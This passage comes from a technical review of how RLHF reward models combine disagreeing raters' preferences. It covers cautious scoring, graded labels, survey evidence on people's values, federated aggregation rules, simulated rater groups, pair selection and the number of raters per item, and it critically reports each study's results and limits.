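| Categorical, using the cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious score, which lowers the rank of any response that would score very badly with some raters or on some criteria. Predicting a spread did not help by itself. With average scores, both new models preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did.

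This effectively changes the voting rule to one resembling least misery, which scores an option by its lowest individual rating. If the raters' true utilities were available, least misery would select B in the antidepressant example, where B's lowest utility is 7 and A's is 1. In the original savings example it would select C, whose lowest utility is 3, against 1 for B and 0 for A. Both choices also happen to have the highest total utility. Least misery lets a few raters veto a response that everyone else loves, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

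This experiment used only binary labels, so it didn't test what happens with graded ones. The conflict also came from two sets of instructions rather than from raters who wanted different things. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a language model on their scores.

The formula can mispredict raters' choices when their scores for two responses rise and fall together, because it treats those scores as unrelated. Suppose every rater scores A 0.1 points higher than B, but some raters like both responses a great deal and others dislike both, so each response's scores have a spread of 2. Every rater would choose A, but the formula predicts that only 51% would.

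*Diverging Preferences* adapts the method to allow for this correlation, which it estimates from the share of raters who call the pair a tie. It also uses the grades, counting a difference of less than 0.5 between a rater's scores for the two responses as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Suppose two responses have the same average score. A single score for each can't show how much raters disagree about the pair, but the standard deviation of the difference between raters' scores can. If it is 0.25, the model predicts that 95% of raters will call a tie. If it is 2, only 20% will, and about 23% will significantly prefer each response.

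| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: finds disputes | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: finds disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, pooled binary labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread, binary labels | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Average and spread, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Full distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

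Accuracy here is agreement with individual raters' labels, and the columns for finding disputes give the AUROC. The second and third rows come closest to testing the effect of label type, because both models predict a spread but only one uses ties and grades. That model was 11 to 13 points more accurate, but it also used a different loss and allowed for correlated scores, so the grades may not explain the whole difference.

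The graded version was hardly more accurate than the plain Bradley–Terry model in the first row. It was better at finding disputes, and on HelpSteer2 the model that predicted the distribution of raters' scores did better still. Even so, an AUROC of 0.648 means the model ranked a disputed pair as more divisive than an undisputed one only about 65% of the time. That might be enough to flag pairs for more raters to judge, but would be a poor basis for deciding individual cases.

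### Reasons that labels leave out

Predicting how raters will divide, even perfectly, does not explain why they disagree. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote in the PRISM survey about how an AI model should behave, coding each answer for the values the person requested or rejected.

Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value reached a quarter. But respondents meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims backed by expert consensus, some wanted all sides of an argument, and a few wanted facts that "political correctness" might suppress. Two raters could therefore both prioritize truthfulness and still choose different responses.

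Respondents disagreed about other values. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human, and of those, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not and the rest were mixed. About 11% mentioned guardrails, of whom 65% were in favour and 23% against.

Many people also attached conditions to their preferences, such as that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Neither a binary nor a graded label on one pair can express this. If a rater marks a chatty response as "much worse", the grade shows that she dislikes it here but not that she would welcome it on request. So even a perfect record of preference intensity would not recover everything that binary labels lose.

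The figures are rough. Answers averaged 40 words, so someone who didn't mention privacy may still care about it, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49). The survey question also invited respondents to describe how the AI should adapt to different contexts, which probably encouraged conditional answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that well-funded models still make false statements, and take this as a sign that current methods fail to identify what people want. That inference is doubtful, because developers may know that users want accuracy and still be unable to provide it. The study did not train a reward model, so it did not test any voting rule or type of label.

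### Aggregation rules for survey groups

In federated RLHF, each group keeps its own preference data and sends the developer only scores for the language model's responses. The developer then combines the scores. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) varied both the rule for combining scores and the kind of reward in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*.

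The groups in this experiment were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. For each country, a small model predicted what share of respondents had chosen each answer to a survey question. The language model Gemma 2 2B then had to predict those shares or rank the answers by popularity, and each country's model scored its responses. Although the survey data came from people, no person judged Gemma's responses.

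Srewa and colleagues compared four rules for combining the countries' scores. Three used one each of the average, the lowest score and the highest score. The fourth, their own adaptive rule, gave more weight to countries that the model had served badly so far, and used the average when the scores were similar.

The table shows the ranking task with what the paper calls a Borda reward, though it is not a Borda count. With four answers, the model earns 4 points for getting first place right, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for fourth, and the total is divided by 10. The fairness index is 1 when every country gets the same score.

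| Rule for combining countries' scores | Fairness index | Average score | Score of the worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Highest | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Lowest | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The adaptive rule had the best average and fairness index. The paper's text says it also had the best result for the worst-served country, but the paper's table shows that plain averaging did best on that measure. The rule that uses the lowest score, which should protect the worst-served country, did worst. However, the differences are 0.01 to 0.03 and are reported without error bars, so they don't establish a ranking.

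A high fairness index can also mean that the model performs equally badly for every country. When the researchers rewarded only exact rankings in the task of predicting shares, the index for exact rankings was a perfect 1.00 under all four rules, but the best average score was 0.29.

The kind of reward made more difference than the rule in that task. The researchers measured how far the predicted shares were from each country's, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Under plain averaging, the distance was 0.05 when the reward used the shares themselves, and 0.07 to 0.09 when it used only the order of the answers. Changing the rule but not the reward changed the distance by at most 0.02. As expected, the model matched the shares better when its reward depended on them. The shares record how many people in a country chose each answer, not how much they cared, so these results don't compare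 binary labels with intensity-weighted methods.

### Simulated raters

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested pooling preferences from 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed answers, and one technical, formal answers. The raters gave 971 binary labels on responses to 20 prompts.

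The researchers trained one reward model on the pooled labels. They then clustered the data into three sets, without using group identities, and trained a separate reward model on each. They measured accuracy as agreement with the labels of simulated raters held out of training.

| Group | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| First | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Third | 40.3% | 73.1% |
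| All | 46.9% | 67.9% |

With separate models, the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 points to 9.6. Each of the three groups had 20 raters, so the experiment can't show what happens when one group outnumbers the others, although Gopinadh and colleagues interpret the result as a majority dominating two minorities.

The pooled model is also a weak baseline, because random guessing would be right 50% of the time. It was a simple statistical model with 768 input features and only about 730 training labels, and a better-trained pooled model might have done better. The experiment does illustrate how much accuracy a single score can lose when groups want opposite things. But it keeps the groups' preferences separate, so a developer who needs one answer for everyone would still have to choose a voting rule. It also doesn't compare label types.

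Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, used simulations to study a different problem, how to choose which pairs to label when labels are expensive. They gave each of 100 items a true value, generated noisy comparisons from those values, and measured how closely each method's estimates correlated with the true values.

They describe the standard practice as drawing pairs at random and fitting a Bradley–Terry model. One alternative, which they call Borda–Copeland, compares every item with every other and counts wins. It reached a correlation of about 0.96 but needed 4,950 comparisons for a single round. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, runs in rounds like a chess tournament and favours pairs whose result is hard to predict. It chooses pairs with a large $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated chance that the first item wins. This value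 is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a 90–10 pair.

Swiss InfoGain did best for most budgets and stopped after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Borda–Copeland clearly overtook it only above 15,000 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to clearly overtake Swiss InfoGain and about 20,000 to match Borda–Copeland.

With one label per pair, an item's Borda and Copeland scores both equal its number of wins, so the study does not compare those two rules, despite the methods' names. It tests how to select pairs and score items while keeping the type of label fixed. Every simulated rater was estimating the same true value, so the study does not show that Borda handles disagreement better than Bradley–Terry. With real raters, a pair may stay close to 50–50 because people want different things, and a method that selects pairs with unpredictable results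 could use a large share of its comparisons on such pairs.

### How many raters per item?

A fixed budget can pay for one label on each of 1,000 items or ten labels on each of 100. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice for test sets that developers use to decide which of two AI models agrees better with people. In a later summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often require more than ten.

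The best number of raters per prompt depends on what the developer wants to measure. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A in the antidepressant example. The majority of five randomly chosen raters will favour A 84% of the time. If the developer wants to know the majority's choice, adding prompts is usually better than adding raters, because the remaining errors tend to average out over many prompts. But the share of those five raters who prefer A will typically differ from the true 70% by about 20 percentage points. With 100 raters, the typical error falls to about 5 points. A developer who wants to know how opinion divides on each prompt therefore needs many more raters.

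Pandita and colleagues simulated this with distributions fitted to human ratings of social media comments, chatbot conversations and other text. In each simulation, one AI model's answers followed the same distribution as people's, while a second model's answers had added noise. They then checked how reliably a test could detect that the first model was better. One measure was how often a model's most common answer matched the human majority. Another, total variation, was how far the model's distribution of answers was from the human one.

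| Data | Majority: total ratings | Majority: raters per item | Distribution: total ratings | Distribution: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

Each total is the smallest budget tested that gave a statistically significant result at one level of added noise, and the table lists the number of raters per item that produced the strongest result for that budget. Measuring the whole distribution needed fewer ratings, provided the developer concentrated them on a few items. With 1,000 ratings and 120 raters per item, the toxicity test would contain about eight comments.

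In another simulation based on the toxicity data, the budget was 2,500 ratings. The researchers counted how often the better model got the better score:

| Raters per item | Majority measure | Distribution measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 70% | 78% |
| 25 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 23% | 87% |

With one rater per item, both measures rank the models identically, because a single label is both the majority and the whole distribution. Adding raters only made the test worse for the majority measure. For the distribution measure, the test was worst with a mid-range number of raters, and only slightly better with 250 raters than with one.

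The best number of raters per item also depends on how reliability is defined. When the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the strongest significance test, the best number for the distribution measure fell to between five and seven on the three datasets above, so "more than ten" is not a general rule. The number of possible answers can matter too. For one question about job-related tweets, with 12 possible answers, even the majority measure worked best with 100 raters per item. An earlier study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible for the same total budget.

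These simulations test whether to score AI models against the majority or the full range of opinion, which is a choice about how to combine raters. They don't compare binary labels with graded ones. Pandita and colleagues did not collect new ratings to check their recommendations, which they say was beyond their budget. Their raters also classified single items, whereas raters for a reward model usually compare two responses, and a reward model can learn about one pair from labels on similar pairs, so the best numbers for training could be quite different.

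The number of raters also affects how much disagreement a dataset seems to contain. If one person in five would dissent on a pair, four randomly chosen raters will be unanimous 41% of the time, and ten only 11% of the time. If MultiPref had used more than four raters per pair, they would probably have disagreed on more than 39% of the pairs.
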